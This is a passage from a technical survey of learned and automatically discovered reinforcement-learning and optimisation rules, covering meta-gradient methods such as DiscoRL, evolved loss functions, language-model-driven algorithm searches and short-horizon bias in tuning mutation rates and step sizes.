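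In exchange, the method needs only as much memory as ordinary training, however long the lifetime. The score is the finished agent's return, so it includes all the delayed effects of η. The only bias comes from the size of the perturbations. This bias accounts for the difference between −0.26 and −0.25 above, and smaller perturbations reduce it.

Which method is better depends mostly on how much computation a lifetime takes. Lu and colleagues used Brax, a robot simulator that runs on the same processors as the neural networks, and could train hundreds of agents per minute, which is fast enough to make evolution strategies practical. If a lifetime takes 200 million steps of a video game, a method that learns from every short window of it has a large advantage, even if what it learns is biased.

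### Four rules from 2018 to 2022

Evolved Policy Gradients (EPG) learned a loss function that is computed from an agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps. Early in the outer loop, Houthooft and colleagues mixed it with a standard policy-gradient loss, then reduced the standard loss's share to zero. They trained a separate loss for each family of similar tasks, such as hopping robots with different masses and friction. New agents learned faster with it than with PPO, the standard algorithm. In several families they did so without receiving any rewards, because the loss already contained what those tasks required. Learning without rewards would help a robot that trains in simulation and then works where nobody can measure its reward, but an agent cannot learn a new goal from a loss that ignores rewards.

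The evolved loss generalized somewhat beyond the tasks it evolved on. Houthooft and colleagues evolved a loss on a four-legged robot whose goals always lay to its right, then used that loss to train new robots to reach goals on the left. An agent trained with RL², which stores its learning procedure in the policy network's memory, kept walking to the right. EPG failed when agents trained for much longer than the lifetimes in the outer loop, but starting some of those lifetimes from partly trained agents fixed this.

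MetaGenRL replaced evolution strategies with a meta-gradient. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, gave each agent a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the return after an action. A critic is differentiable even though the environment is not. The outer loop could therefore make one update with the learned loss L,

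θ′ = θ − ∇θ L(θ; η)

and follow the derivative of Q(s, π_θ′(s)) with respect to η. This takes a single update instead of a whole lifetime, and meta-training needed 12 million steps in total. In the same comparison, EPG did badly even with a billion, though that is only about a tenth of what Houthooft and colleagues had used for the hopping robot.

The quality of the critic limits how well the shortcut works. Kirsch and colleagues tried making three or five updates before using the critic, and five gave worse results. They suggest that the gradients become less reliable as the policy moves away from its current parameters. The learned loss also needed value estimates as an input, and without them new agents made no meaningful progress.

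MetaGenRL could train agents on tasks unlike those in its outer loop. A rule learned on a moon-landing game and a running robot trained hopping robots to an average return of 2,363, compared with 1,894 for PPO and 2,718 for a stronger hand-designed algorithm. But a rule learned on four walking and running robots transferred poorly to the moon-landing game, scoring −148 compared with 187 for PPO.

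LPG went further by removing the value function, which all these rules had either used or left to a standard algorithm. Oh and colleagues tested this choice against a variant that learned only the policy update and used a conventional value function. The variant was easier to meta-train but produced a worse rule. When they examined LPG's predictions in grid worlds, a small network could recover the true values from the 30 numbers, including values for discount factors other than the one in use. Meta-training had thus produced a form of value function that held more information than a single number can. Two agents that started with different random predictions also converged to nearly the same ones.

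Meta-training LPG became unstable without penalties on extreme outputs or without a separate procedure that chose a suitable learning rate for each environment. Although the finished rule was meta-trained only on toy problems, agents trained with it outperformed humans on 14 Atari games. The rule also beat the hand-designed algorithm A2C on a few games, but A2C was better overall. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues later studied how the choice of meta-training environments affects this gap.

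Lu and colleagues took the opposite approach and searched a much smaller space. They relied on Mirror Learning, a theory of algorithms that maximise

rA − D(r, A)

averaged over the agent's experience. Here r is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and the advantage A is the amount by which the action beats the policy's average in that state. The drift function D penalises large changes of policy. If D is never negative, and both D and its slope are zero at r = 1, the exact form of the algorithm improves at every step and converges to an optimal policy. Practical versions only approximate this.

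PPO fits the template with a drift that is zero until r leaves a band around 1, usually from 0.8 to 1.2. For an action with A = 1, the objective at r = 1.2 is 1.2. At r = 1.5, the drift is 0.3 and the objective is still 1.2, so raising r above the band does not increase the objective.

In Learned Policy Optimisation, Lu and colleagues replaced PPO's drift with a small network. Its inputs are all zero at r = 1 and it has no constant terms, so it meets the conditions whatever its weights are. When they evolved it from scratch, it developed a cut-off like PPO's. Their main version started close to PPO and outperformed it in Brax, including in environments not used in the outer loop. Because the drift depends only on r and A, they could plot it, identify the features that mattered, and write a formula with the same features. That formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation, also outperformed PPO.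 People can read and check it like any hand-designed algorithm, which is rarely possible with a learned rule.

### DiscoRL

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) returned to the search for a complete rule, using far more computing power. As in LPG, agents make predictions with no predefined meaning, and a shared "meta-network" determines how the predictions and the policy should change. The meta-network starts with random weights, and meta-gradients from the whole population of agents then improve it.

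The agents also predict more than those of LPG. Luo and Li (2026) report in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* that some of these predictions depend on the action as well as the state. The agents also estimate the value of each action. Luo (2026) explains in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* that, besides the memory it uses within a stretch of experience, the meta-network keeps a recurrent state that persists across updates for the agent's whole lifetime. The rule can therefore treat the same experience differently early and late in training.

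Gaspard (2026), who reran the discovery procedure on a small scale in *GREMLIN*, reports that each agent was replaced with a fresh one after 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps. The replacements matter because a rule that only updated experienced agents would not be optimized for training beginners.

**Disco57**, the first main rule, was learned from the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. Its interquartile mean, the usual summary of Atari results, was 13.86. This is the average of the middle half of its scores, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) lists this result as better than those of earlier hand-designed rules.

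All 57 of those games had influenced the rule, so 13.86 is a score on the meta-training environments. The agents started from scratch, and the rule could not simply supply a finished policy, but it could still suit Atari in ways that do not carry over. Benchmarks outside the discovery set provide better evidence. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues kept the rule fixed and used it to train new agents on the 3D tasks of DMLab-30, the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and ProcGen, whose game levels vary at random. Across their benchmarks, DiscoRL either beat the state of the art or was competitive with it. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used in discovery.

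Adding ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the discovery set gave a stronger rule, Disco103. Only its results on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban therefore still count as tests on new environments. The discovered rules improved as the environments became more numerous, varied and complex, and as the agents gathered more experience. On a much smaller scale, LPG's results on Atari had also improved as the number of toy environments grew.

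**Experience and computation.** According to Gaspard, discovering the best Disco57 rule took about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in all. Agents in the published Atari evaluation train for 200 million steps, so discovery used only about three training runs' worth of experience per game, which is surprisingly little for a new algorithm. It required much more computation than three ordinary runs, because every meta-gradient requires differentiating through the agents' updates. Discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores 60 hours, about 320 times the core-hours used for LPG, without adjusting for differences between chip generations. To fit the meta-gradients into memory, the team used the mixed method of Kemaev and colleagues, recomputed activations, lowered numerical precision, and moved parameters out of the processors' memory when they were not in use.

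### What the rule discovered and what people supplied

Oh and colleagues found that the predictions had come to track events in the moderately near future. Some anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it will spread its probability over the available actions. An ordinary value function contains neither directly. It gives a single number for the expected return, which does not distinguish one large reward soon from many small ones or show how settled the agent's behaviour will be.

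Other parts of DiscoRL are conventional. It has a built-in value function, whereas LPG had to learn a substitute for one. In Luo's reconstruction of Disco103, the value estimate is learned by bootstrapping, with targets based on rewards and the agent's own later estimates. The targets follow Retrace, a hand-designed method for learning from experience gathered by an older version of the policy. A fixed formula compresses large values, and the agent then represents each value as probabilities over 601 categories. People also chose the meta-network's inputs and the form of its outputs. The outer loop could learn how to use these parts but did not have to discover them.

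DiscoRL's designers supplied it with value functions and bootstrapping, so the claim that a machine discovered the algorithm is narrower than it may sound. These parts alone cannot explain the results, however, because the hand-designed competitors use them too. DiscoRL adds a learned procedure that combines them with the new predictions.

### Audits and reruns in 2026

Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025) contains the weights of Disco103 and code for using and discovering rules, which has let outsiders examine the result. One developer announced a version for the machine-learning library PyTorch in *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*.

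Luo used a PyTorch version, checked against the original, to test what the persistent recurrent state contributes. The main test was Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. With the state intact, agents learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by any factor from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the state to zero after each update, they learned well only for factors from 1 to 1,000. The state therefore seems to help the rule adjust to small rewards. On a small version of the Atari game Breakout, agents handled every tested reward scale even when the state was reset.

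On a larger version of Catch, agents scored 0.97 with a normal state, 0.79 when Luo kept resetting it, and 0.95 when Luo froze it after 400 updates. Most of the benefit in this game therefore came from information stored in the state early on.

Luo also found a case where a difference in the agents' memory capacity explained a rule's apparent advantage. After the effects of the actions in Catch were swapped, agents trained by Disco103 recovered faster than agents trained by DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values. But the DQN agents had a different capacity for storing old experience, most of which was now misleading. With equal capacity, DQN recovered slightly faster. On DeepSea, an exploration test where the only worthwhile reward comes after a long sequence of correct actions, Disco103 solved 12 of 15 runs at a depth of 12. A2C and DQN each solved 11, so the learned rule had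 no clear advantage in exploration.

Gaspard tested whether the discovery procedure works without any human-designed games. In sixteen environments, random neural networks determined how the state changed and which actions earned rewards. The search used 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer than for Disco57, and 616 hours of graphics processor time. The resulting rule trained better agents than the untrained meta-network on all 26 evaluation games, including six designed by humans. It had therefore learned something general about learning, but DQN beat it on all six human-designed games. Gaspard ran the discovery procedure only once, so it is unclear how often it would succeed.

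In the same experiment, Disco103 did poorly with small agents. Gaspard trained them for 4 million steps, and on Atari they received the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen. Disco103 beat DQN on two of the six human-designed games and lost on four. On Breakout, which is in its discovery set, it averaged 1.55 points, compared with 1.42 for the untrained meta-network and 9.18 for DQN. Gaspard used one learning rate for all the learned rules and notes that an unsuitable one can hold back a good rule, so these scores may understate what Disco103 can do. Still, the Breakout result shows that having a game in the discovery set doesn't guarantee good performance on it. A rule discovered with large networks, images and long lifetimes may need similar conditions to work well.

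Luo and Li also changed the setting by adding a teammate that learns. Disco103 comes from single-agent environments, where the rest of the world does not adapt to the learner. In a navigation task, a team's return rose by 1.07 during a short training run. Yet the agent trained by Disco103 did slightly worse than before training when it was paired with the untrained version of its partner. The team had improved through the partner's learning and the fit between the two agents, so judging the rule by the team's score alone would have credited it with progress that its own agent had not made. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, both with the original teammate and with unfamiliar ones.

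## Learning algorithms searched as formulas and code

Luo had to reset and freeze Disco103's memory to find out what it contributes, because nobody can work that out from a neural network's weights. When a learning rule is instead written as a formula or a short program, researchers can check it for mistakes, analyse it mathematically and predict where it will fail. It also takes only a few operations per update, and anyone can copy it into other software. Discovered Policy Optimisation was such a formula, but people wrote it after studying a learned network. Other searches look for the formula or program directly.

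Formulas and code are harder to search because there is no meta-gradient. The outer loop has to train agents with each complete candidate, and most random edits either break the program or change nothing that matters.

### Early learned formulas

One way to keep the gradient is to fix the form of the rule and search only over its coefficients. Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier proposed this in 1991 in *Learning a Synaptic Learning Rule*. They treated the change in a connection between two neurons as a function with adjustable parameters, whose inputs are all available at that connection. A simple rule of this type, for a connection of strength w between neurons with activities x and y, is

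Δw = θ₁xy + θ₂y²w

When θ₂ = 0 and θ₁ is positive, connections between active neurons grow without limit. Setting θ₂ = −θ₁ instead gives Oja's rule, in which the second term limits this growth. The search can find either rule, but not one that needs a term people left out.

In 1994 the same three researchers used genetic programming, which evolves the formula itself. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) cites both papers as forerunners of its search. AutoML-Zero (2020) is more similar to that search and evolved complete algorithms for supervised learning from basic mathematical operations. Lion followed in 2023, after the 30,000 evaluations mentioned earlier. It moves every parameter by the same amount at each step and uses past and present gradients only to choose the direction.

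### Evolving a loss function

Co-Reyes and colleagues applied this kind of search to agents that choose among a few discrete actions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest return, as estimated by a network Q(s, a), and the outer loop searches for the loss that trains this network. In DQN, the loss is δ², where

δ = Q(s, a) − Y

Y = r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and Q⁻ is an older copy of the network that stays fixed during the update. δ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value predicted now and the sum of the reward and the value predicted one step later.

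The search represents a loss as a graph. Some nodes hold inputs such as the reward, others hold network weights, and up to 20 more perform operations such as adding, taking a maximum or taking a logarithm. Each input and output has a type, such as "action" or "number", so a mutation cannot add a state to a probability. Because no node depends on a particular environment, the same graph works in all of them. One cycle goes as follows:

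1. Draw 25 of the 300 programs in the population at random and take the best as the parent.
2. Replace one node of the parent with a random operation and random inputs of the right types.
3. Reject the child without training if its output is not a single number or does not depend on the network's weights.
4. Run the child on ten random inputs. If its outputs match those of an earlier program, give it that program's score.
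5. Train an agent with the child on CartPole, a quick pole-balancing task, and stop if the agent does badly.
6. Train agents on the remaining environments, add the child to the population and remove the oldest member.

The score is the average return over the whole of training, so it favours losses that train agents quickly. Towards the end of a search, about 70% of the proposed programs duplicated earlier ones and the CartPole test eliminated about 40% of the rest, so only about 18% received the full evaluation. These shortcuts let 300 processors get through about 20,000 programs in 72 hours, or roughly one processor-hour each. One drawback of reusing scores is that if the original score was partly due to luck, its duplicates receive the same distorted score.

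The search started from random programs, scored them on CartPole and a moon-landing game, and arrived at the DQN loss. With CartPole alone, it found a version without the discount factor γ, which was good enough for that task. The search had no example of temporal-difference learning, so this is a real rediscovery. But the researchers had supplied the value network, the maximum over actions and the rule for choosing actions from the values, and the DQN loss takes only seven nodes to assemble from these parts.

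### What the extra term in DQNReg does

Starting the population from the DQN loss raised the final training score by 40% compared with starting from random programs. Two of the resulting rules performed well outside the environments that shaped them. The simpler one, DQNReg, is

L = δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a)

The new term pushes down the value of whichever action the agent took. Co-Reyes and colleagues say this helps by counteracting DQN's known tendency to overestimate values, which arises because the maximum in Y picks the largest of several noisy estimates. The error then spreads from state to state.

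A little algebra shows exactly how strong the push is. Y is constant during an update, so completing the square gives

L = (Q(s, a) − (Y − 0.05))² + constant

DQNReg therefore makes the same updates as DQN would if the environment subtracted 0.05 from the reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, this lowers the value of a state 20 steps from the goal by about 0.9, in grid worlds where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. This explains why the researchers found that DQNReg's estimates ended well below the true values. A penalty per step can help in such worlds because it favours short routes, but it could do harm where rewards are small. If a task gave a reward of 0.01 for every step survived, the agent would learn as if the reward were −0.04, which would favour ending the episode early.

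The other rule, DQNClipped, applies a similar push only when the value is slightly above its target. In the training runs the researchers examined, it behaved like ordinary DQN about 95% of the time.

DQNReg matched or beat DQN and an improved version, double DQN, on almost all of the small control tasks and grid worlds. It also scored highest on all four Atari games tested, with 65,516 points on Road Runner compared with 39,544 for DQN. The Atari baselines came from earlier papers, so differences in training set-up may account for some of the gap. Researchers were already using other penalties, such as conservative Q-learning, to keep value estimates low. DQNReg is a new formula for the same purpose, which is easy to recognize because the formula is simple.

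### When a language model proposes the edits

A random mutation replaces one node regardless of what the rest of the program does. A language model can take the program, its scores and its error messages as input, and rewrite a whole component so that it still works with the rest of the program. Researchers no longer need to list the permitted operations in advance. Some programs still fail. *EVOM* (Zhang, Wang and Wu, 2026), which evolves network architectures and keeps PPO as the learning rule, gives a broken program a score of −1000, so it is unlikely to become a parent.

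Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, tried this on a narrow target, a single loss function. The loss trains a language model on pairs of answers of which a person preferred one. It depends on a number ρ, which is zero at the start of training and rises as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than the original model did. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the loss

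log(1 + exp(−βρ))

where β controls how closely the model stays to the original.

GPT-4 received the code and scores of several known losses and wrote a new loss. If the code failed a few automatic tests, GPT-4 got the error message and tried again. If it passed, the researchers used the loss to train a model of about 7 billion parameters, scored the model on MT-Bench (a set of conversations that GPT-4 also graded), and added the result to the prompt. They tested about 100 losses this way.

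The loss they named DiscoPOP mixes the DPO loss with an exponential one:

(1 − w) log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w exp(−βρ)

The weight w rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as βρ passes through zero. Both components and the idea of mixing losses are familiar, but the shape of the mixture is unusual. The loss is 0.847 at the start of training, where βρ = 0. It has a local minimum of 0.786 at βρ = −0.12 and a local maximum of 0.878 at about βρ = 0.075. The first gradient steps therefore push the model towards the answers that people rejected, and it can settle at the local minimum.

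With β = 0.05, the value used in the search, this did little harm. At β = 0.01 the dip and the hump are five times as wide in ρ, and a model meant to write positive film reviews got stuck writing mostly negative ones. Lu and colleagues suspect the dip caused this. Training also collapsed when β was 2.5 or more. The search could not select against either failure because it never varied β.

On AlpacaEval, another test of conversation, the model trained with DiscoPOP beat GPT-4's answers 13.2% of the time and the one trained with DPO 11.2%, with standard errors of about one point. On summaries of forum posts, it did slightly worse than DPO. The loss that scored best in the search, 7.98 compared with DPO's 7.89, won only 10.7% of the time on AlpacaEval. DiscoPOP ranked sixth on MT-Bench among the seven new losses listed, and the researchers singled it out partly for its results on the other tasks.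 Because those results influenced the choice, the tasks no longer count as a strict held-out set.

### AlphaEvolve and algorithms for games

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code with language models, has searched a larger space. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used it to improve counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard way to compute strategies for games with hidden information, such as poker.

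CFR plays a game against itself many times. At each decision it records every action's regret, the amount by which the action would have done better than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive accumulated regrets. If three actions have accumulated regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their next probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. CFR outputs the average of its strategies from all iterations. The exploitability of this average strategy, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best response, is zero at an equilibrium.

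Li and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite three pieces of the algorithm: how regrets accumulate, how they turn into a strategy, and how the strategies are averaged. Each candidate ran for 1,000 iterations on four small games, and AlphaEvolve tended to select those with low exploitability as parents. The algorithm and the score involve no randomness, so a candidate cannot score well by luck, though it can still overfit to the four games.

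The best program, VAD-CFR (volatility-adaptive discounted CFR), had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games when compared with hand-designed versions. Its name comes from a mechanism that tracks how much regrets are fluctuating and adjusts how fast old ones fade. The researchers then removed one component at a time and measured how much exploitability typically rose:

| Component removed | Four training games | Other games |
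|---|---|---|
| Leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average | 180,000 times higher | 100 times |
| Forgetting negative regrets much faster than positive ones | 16,000 times | 12 times |
| Anticipating the next regrets when choosing a strategy | 11 million times | 8 times |
| Boosting new positive regrets by 10% | 9 times | 1.6 times |
| Tracking volatility | 7 times | 1.07 times |

Volatility tracking, the feature VAD-CFR is named for, makes almost no difference outside the training games. Li and colleagues therefore kept only the first three components and called the result WOP-CFR. Its exploitability was about six times higher than VAD-CFR's on the training games but 24% lower on the others. The 24% figure may slightly overstate the improvement, since they chose which components to drop partly from results on those games.

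The readable code, unlike the scores, also shows that the algorithm found by the search leaves the first 500 iterations out of its average strategy, exactly half the length of the runs used to score it. Anyone who stopped the algorithm during those iterations would have no average strategy to use.

Li and colleagues also evolved a solver for PSRO, which builds a pool of strategies and trains each new one against a mixture of the old ones. Again, a version simplified by hand did better on new games, by about 13%. People had also simplified Lion by hand, but here removal tests systematically guided the changes. The components of WOP-CFR resemble those of earlier hand-designed algorithms, so it is new mainly in how it combines them and in how far the search pushed the constants. All of these results come from a single run of AlphaEvolve, and another run might find different components.

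### Evolving the whole update rule

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson gave the language model still more freedom in the search for complete update rules described in the first section. They banned actor-critic structures (a policy trained with the help of a value function), temporal-difference losses and value bootstrapping.

Sygkounas and colleagues produced 65% of the new candidates by mutation, in which a language model received a rule with its training measurements and errors and had to rewrite exactly one major component. The other 35% combined two parents. The program chose the first parent for its score and the second for both its score and how much its code differed from the first, to avoid repeatedly combining near-copies. A child entered the population if it scored at least the population's average. Weighting score and difference equally gave a final fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale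 from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 when only the score counted and 0.56 when only the difference did.

Those results came from GPT-5.2. The same search with Claude 4.5 Opus reached only 0.37 to 0.47, so success depends heavily on the quality of the proposals. The researchers took the best rule from each of the two GPT-5.2 runs and asked a language model to suggest a plausible range for every numerical constant. They then sampled values from these ranges and kept the best.

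The table gives the best average return each method reached during training. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, is included. Higher is better. Only the first five environments influenced the evolution.

| Environment | PPO | A2C | DQN | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | – | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 247 | 247 | 250 | – | 241 | 261 |
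| MountainCar | −128 | −134 | −148 | – | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | −64 | −214 | −62 | – | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,579 | 796 | – | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | −3.2 | −6.5 | – | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 49 | – | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 802 | – | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −32.4 | – | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

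The evolved rules clearly win on Swimmer and have the best averages on MountainCar, but SAC's return is about twice that of either rule on HalfCheetah and almost three times as high on Walker2d. The comparison also favors the evolved rules, because their constants were tuned after evolution using tests that included the unseen environments, and because the table reports each run's peak return. In many environments, both rules reached a high return and then lost part of it before training ended.

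CG-FPD, the stronger rule on most of the unseen tasks, trains a model of the environment and uses it to plan. It samples short sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, and samples again around the best ones. The policy network then learns to imitate the first action of the resulting plan. DF-CWP-CP also learns a model, but improves the policy by differentiating through sequences the model predicts, giving less weight to predictions it rates as unreliable.

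Neither rule uses a value function, which the initial prompt had banned. When the researchers added a value estimate to CG-FPD's planner, peak returns fell in all three environments tested, including from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, although results varied less between runs. But the prompt had also banned imitation learning and the cross-entropy method, which CG-FPD uses to resample plans. Fitness measured only returns, so breaking these bans did not lower a rule's fitness. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the discoveries as new combinations of existing mechanisms.

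### Autoresearch

Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, applies the same loop to the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the coding agent may edit one file of 630 lines. The file contains the network architecture, the optimiser and the hyperparameters, so the search covers much more than the update rule.

After each edit, the agent trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. The score, according to Garry's List, is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. This measure does not depend on how the model splits text into tokens, so it allows a fair comparison between designs. The agent improves a single version of the file rather than a population, and uses earlier results to decide what to try next.

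In about two days, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The AI Corner reports that when Karpathy applied them all to a larger model, the training time on his benchmark fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. So the gains carried over to a model the agent had not tested them on, though the two models were closely related.

Most of the changes Karpathy described were corrections. His code lacked a multiplier that sharpens the model's attention, applied no regularisation to one group of parameters, and limited some attention layers to too short a stretch of text. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), Karpathy himself says the improvements are real but not novel research. Critics said he had reinvented AutoML, the established practice of automating such searches. He replied that older architecture searches were far weaker, because his agent can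 write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments and use the internet. In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in a public project on fast training. The agent then added architectural components as well as adjusting settings, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours.

### Discovery or recall

Access to published work makes these searches more productive, but it also makes their originality harder to judge. The random mutations of Co-Reyes and colleagues could not draw on written descriptions of algorithms, whereas the training data of GPT-5.2 almost certainly included descriptions of learned world models, the cross-entropy method and policies that imitate a planner. The scores of CG-FPD, which came from a search with such a model, show that the combination works, but not whether the search could have found the components without human examples. Repeating the search with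 a language model whose training data predate a known algorithm could test whether it finds that algorithm without having read about it.

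## How long a learning rule must run before it is judged

Karpathy's coding agent kept or discarded each change after five minutes of training, so it could not detect changes whose benefits appear only later. The evaluation horizon is how much of an agent's lifetime, or of a lineage's future, passes before the outer loop scores a candidate. A short horizon means each score takes less computation, but it favours candidates that improve quickly over those that would eventually do better. This bias affects evolved mutation rates, tuned step sizes, population-based training and programs that modify themselves.

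### Mutation rates that evolve too low

Self-adaptation scores a mutation rate after one generation, based on how well the candidate that carries it does. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) measured how far the resulting rate is from the best one. They used Avida, a virtual world where small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each of the 3,600 programs had 100 instructions. Every logic function a program evolved to perform doubled its running speed, which let it leave more offspring.

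The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, for about 15,000 generations each. The best rate was about 4.6. They then let programs inherit their rates with small random changes. The rates ended far below 4.6 whether they started at 10 or at 0.001, and those that started at 10 passed through 4.6 on the way down. At a fixed rate of 4.6, populations typically reached about 10^14.5 times the fitness of their ancestor. With evolving rates, they reached 10^4.6 or 10^1.2 times, depending on the starting rate.

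The best fixed mutation rate depended on when the researchers measured fitness. Before generation 50, the lowest rate gave the fittest populations. From generation 50 to 230, a rate of 2.2 did best, and after that 4.6 did. At 4.6 mutations per genome, fewer than one copy in a hundred is free of mutations, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful. A lineage suffers this harm in every generation, while improvements are rare. When Clune and colleagues let programs with a rate of 4.6 compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutating programs won all 50 contests within 40 generations, although they could no longer improve.

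Clune and colleagues suspected that the shape of the fitness landscape was responsible. A landscape is rugged if a population must pass through worse genomes to reach better ones. They built a simpler world with genomes of ten positions, where they could place a valley of low fitness between two peaks. With no valley or a narrow one, evolved rates came close to the best rate. As the valley widened, the best rate rose and the evolved rate fell.

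They also tested whether the wait for an improvement was the cause. A lineage with a rate of 0.24 (the best) competed against one with a rate of 0.06. The 0.24 lineage won 149 of 250 contests when every program started on the lower peak, and 242 of 250 when one of its members started on the far side of the valley. A lower rate also lengthens the wait for the next improvement, which gives an even lower rate time to spread.

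A changing environment may make the benefits of mutation appear sooner. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's simulation of protein evolution, in which selection favoured larger mutational changes when the landscape shifted faster or further. But a changing environment does not reliably help. When Clune and colleagues varied which functions Avida rewarded, the mutation rates still ended up too low. They conclude that a high fixed rate will often beat a self-adapting one on complex problems, although someone has to find that rate first.

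### Getting stuck for ever

Running a search for longer does not always help once its steps have become too small. In *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, Rudolph (2001) proved that such a search can stay at an inferior optimum forever. His proof covers a search that keeps its parent unless the offspring is better, and that adjusts the step size by a feedback rule like the one-fifth rule, which he counts as self-adaptation. At a local optimum, a mutation succeeds only if it jumps to a better region further away. Each failure multiplies the step size by a factor below 1, so the next jump is less likely to reach that region.

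If pₖ is the chance of escaping at attempt k, the chance of never escaping is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If every pₖ is 0.1, this product goes to zero and the search eventually escapes. If p₁ is 0.1 and the chance halves after each failure, the product settles at about 0.81, so about 81% of such searches never escape. Rudolph showed that the chances fall too quickly to guarantee escape, both for normally distributed mutations and for Cauchy mutations, which include far more long jumps. He saw no obvious reason why a search that discards its parents should behave differently, but he did not prove that case.

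Shrinking the steps more slowly can guarantee an escape from a local optimum, but it makes progress towards any optimum very slow. Rudolph preferred to keep the usual rule and occasionally add an offspring drawn from a fixed distribution. Steps drawn from that distribution don't shrink over time, so the chance of escape stays above some positive number.

### Judging a mutation rate by its best result

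Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu (2022), in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*, still judged each mutation rate after one generation, but scored it by the largest improvement it produced in a group of solutions. Their method evolves a separate population of mutation rates and uses each rate to mutate a whole group.

Suppose a low mutation rate improves five solutions by 0.01 and worsens five by 0.01, while a high rate worsens nine by 1 and improves one by 0.5. The low rate has the better average change, 0 against −0.85. But group elite selection chooses the high rate, because a search keeps only its best solutions and so the single gain of 0.5 matters more than the average.

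The method also keeps mutation rates from shrinking to zero. Almost any function is roughly linear over a very short distance, so the effects of tiny mutations on the score average out to zero. But the best of several such mutations still improves the score, on average by an amount proportional to the mutation rate. So unless the slope is zero, a rate near zero always does worse than a slightly larger one.

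Kumar and colleagues compared the evolved rates with those from a compute-intensive look-ahead search, which tried a range of rates for 100 generations each and picked the one with the best outcome. On standard test functions, group elite selection tracked the look-ahead rates more closely than the other methods. Ordinary self-adaptation did about as well on smooth functions but chose rates that were too low on rugged ones. A version that scored each group by its average change did worse, so the gain depends on using the best result.

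The method did worse than the one-fifth rule at evolving image classifiers, and it failed on MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and rewards are very rare. If no member of any group earns a reward, the best result is the same for every mutation rate. The method can credit a mutation rate for a rare success within a group, but not for one that takes several generations.

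### Short-horizon bias in step sizes

A similar mistake occurs when an outer loop tunes the step size η by following a meta-gradient. In one example, the loss is (x² + 0.01y²)/2, which is steep in x and shallow in y. The measured slope in x contains a random error with standard deviation 1, of the kind produced by training on small random batches of data. Training starts at y = 10, with x² equal to 1 on average, so each variable contributes 0.5 to the expected loss.

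With η = 1, each update shrinks y by 1% but replaces x with a new random error. With η = 0.1, the errors in x largely average out, but y shrinks by only 0.1% per update. The table gives the expected loss for two schedules.

| Schedule | After 10 updates | After 300 updates |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1 throughout | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| η = 1 for 280 updates, then 0.1 for 20 | 0.91 | 0.035 |

An outer loop with a horizon of 10 updates selects the first schedule, even though that schedule ends with more than eight times the loss of the second.

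Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this problem in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* and studied a version with 1,000 variables. A schedule optimised for the loss after 250 updates reached a loss of 4.25. A greedy schedule, which chose the best step size and momentum for only the next update each time, ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached with the best fixed settings. The bias requires both noise and curvature that differs between directions. Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimised one. Wu and colleagues also proved that the greedy step size is optimal for gradient descent without momentum when noise and curvature are the same in every direction.

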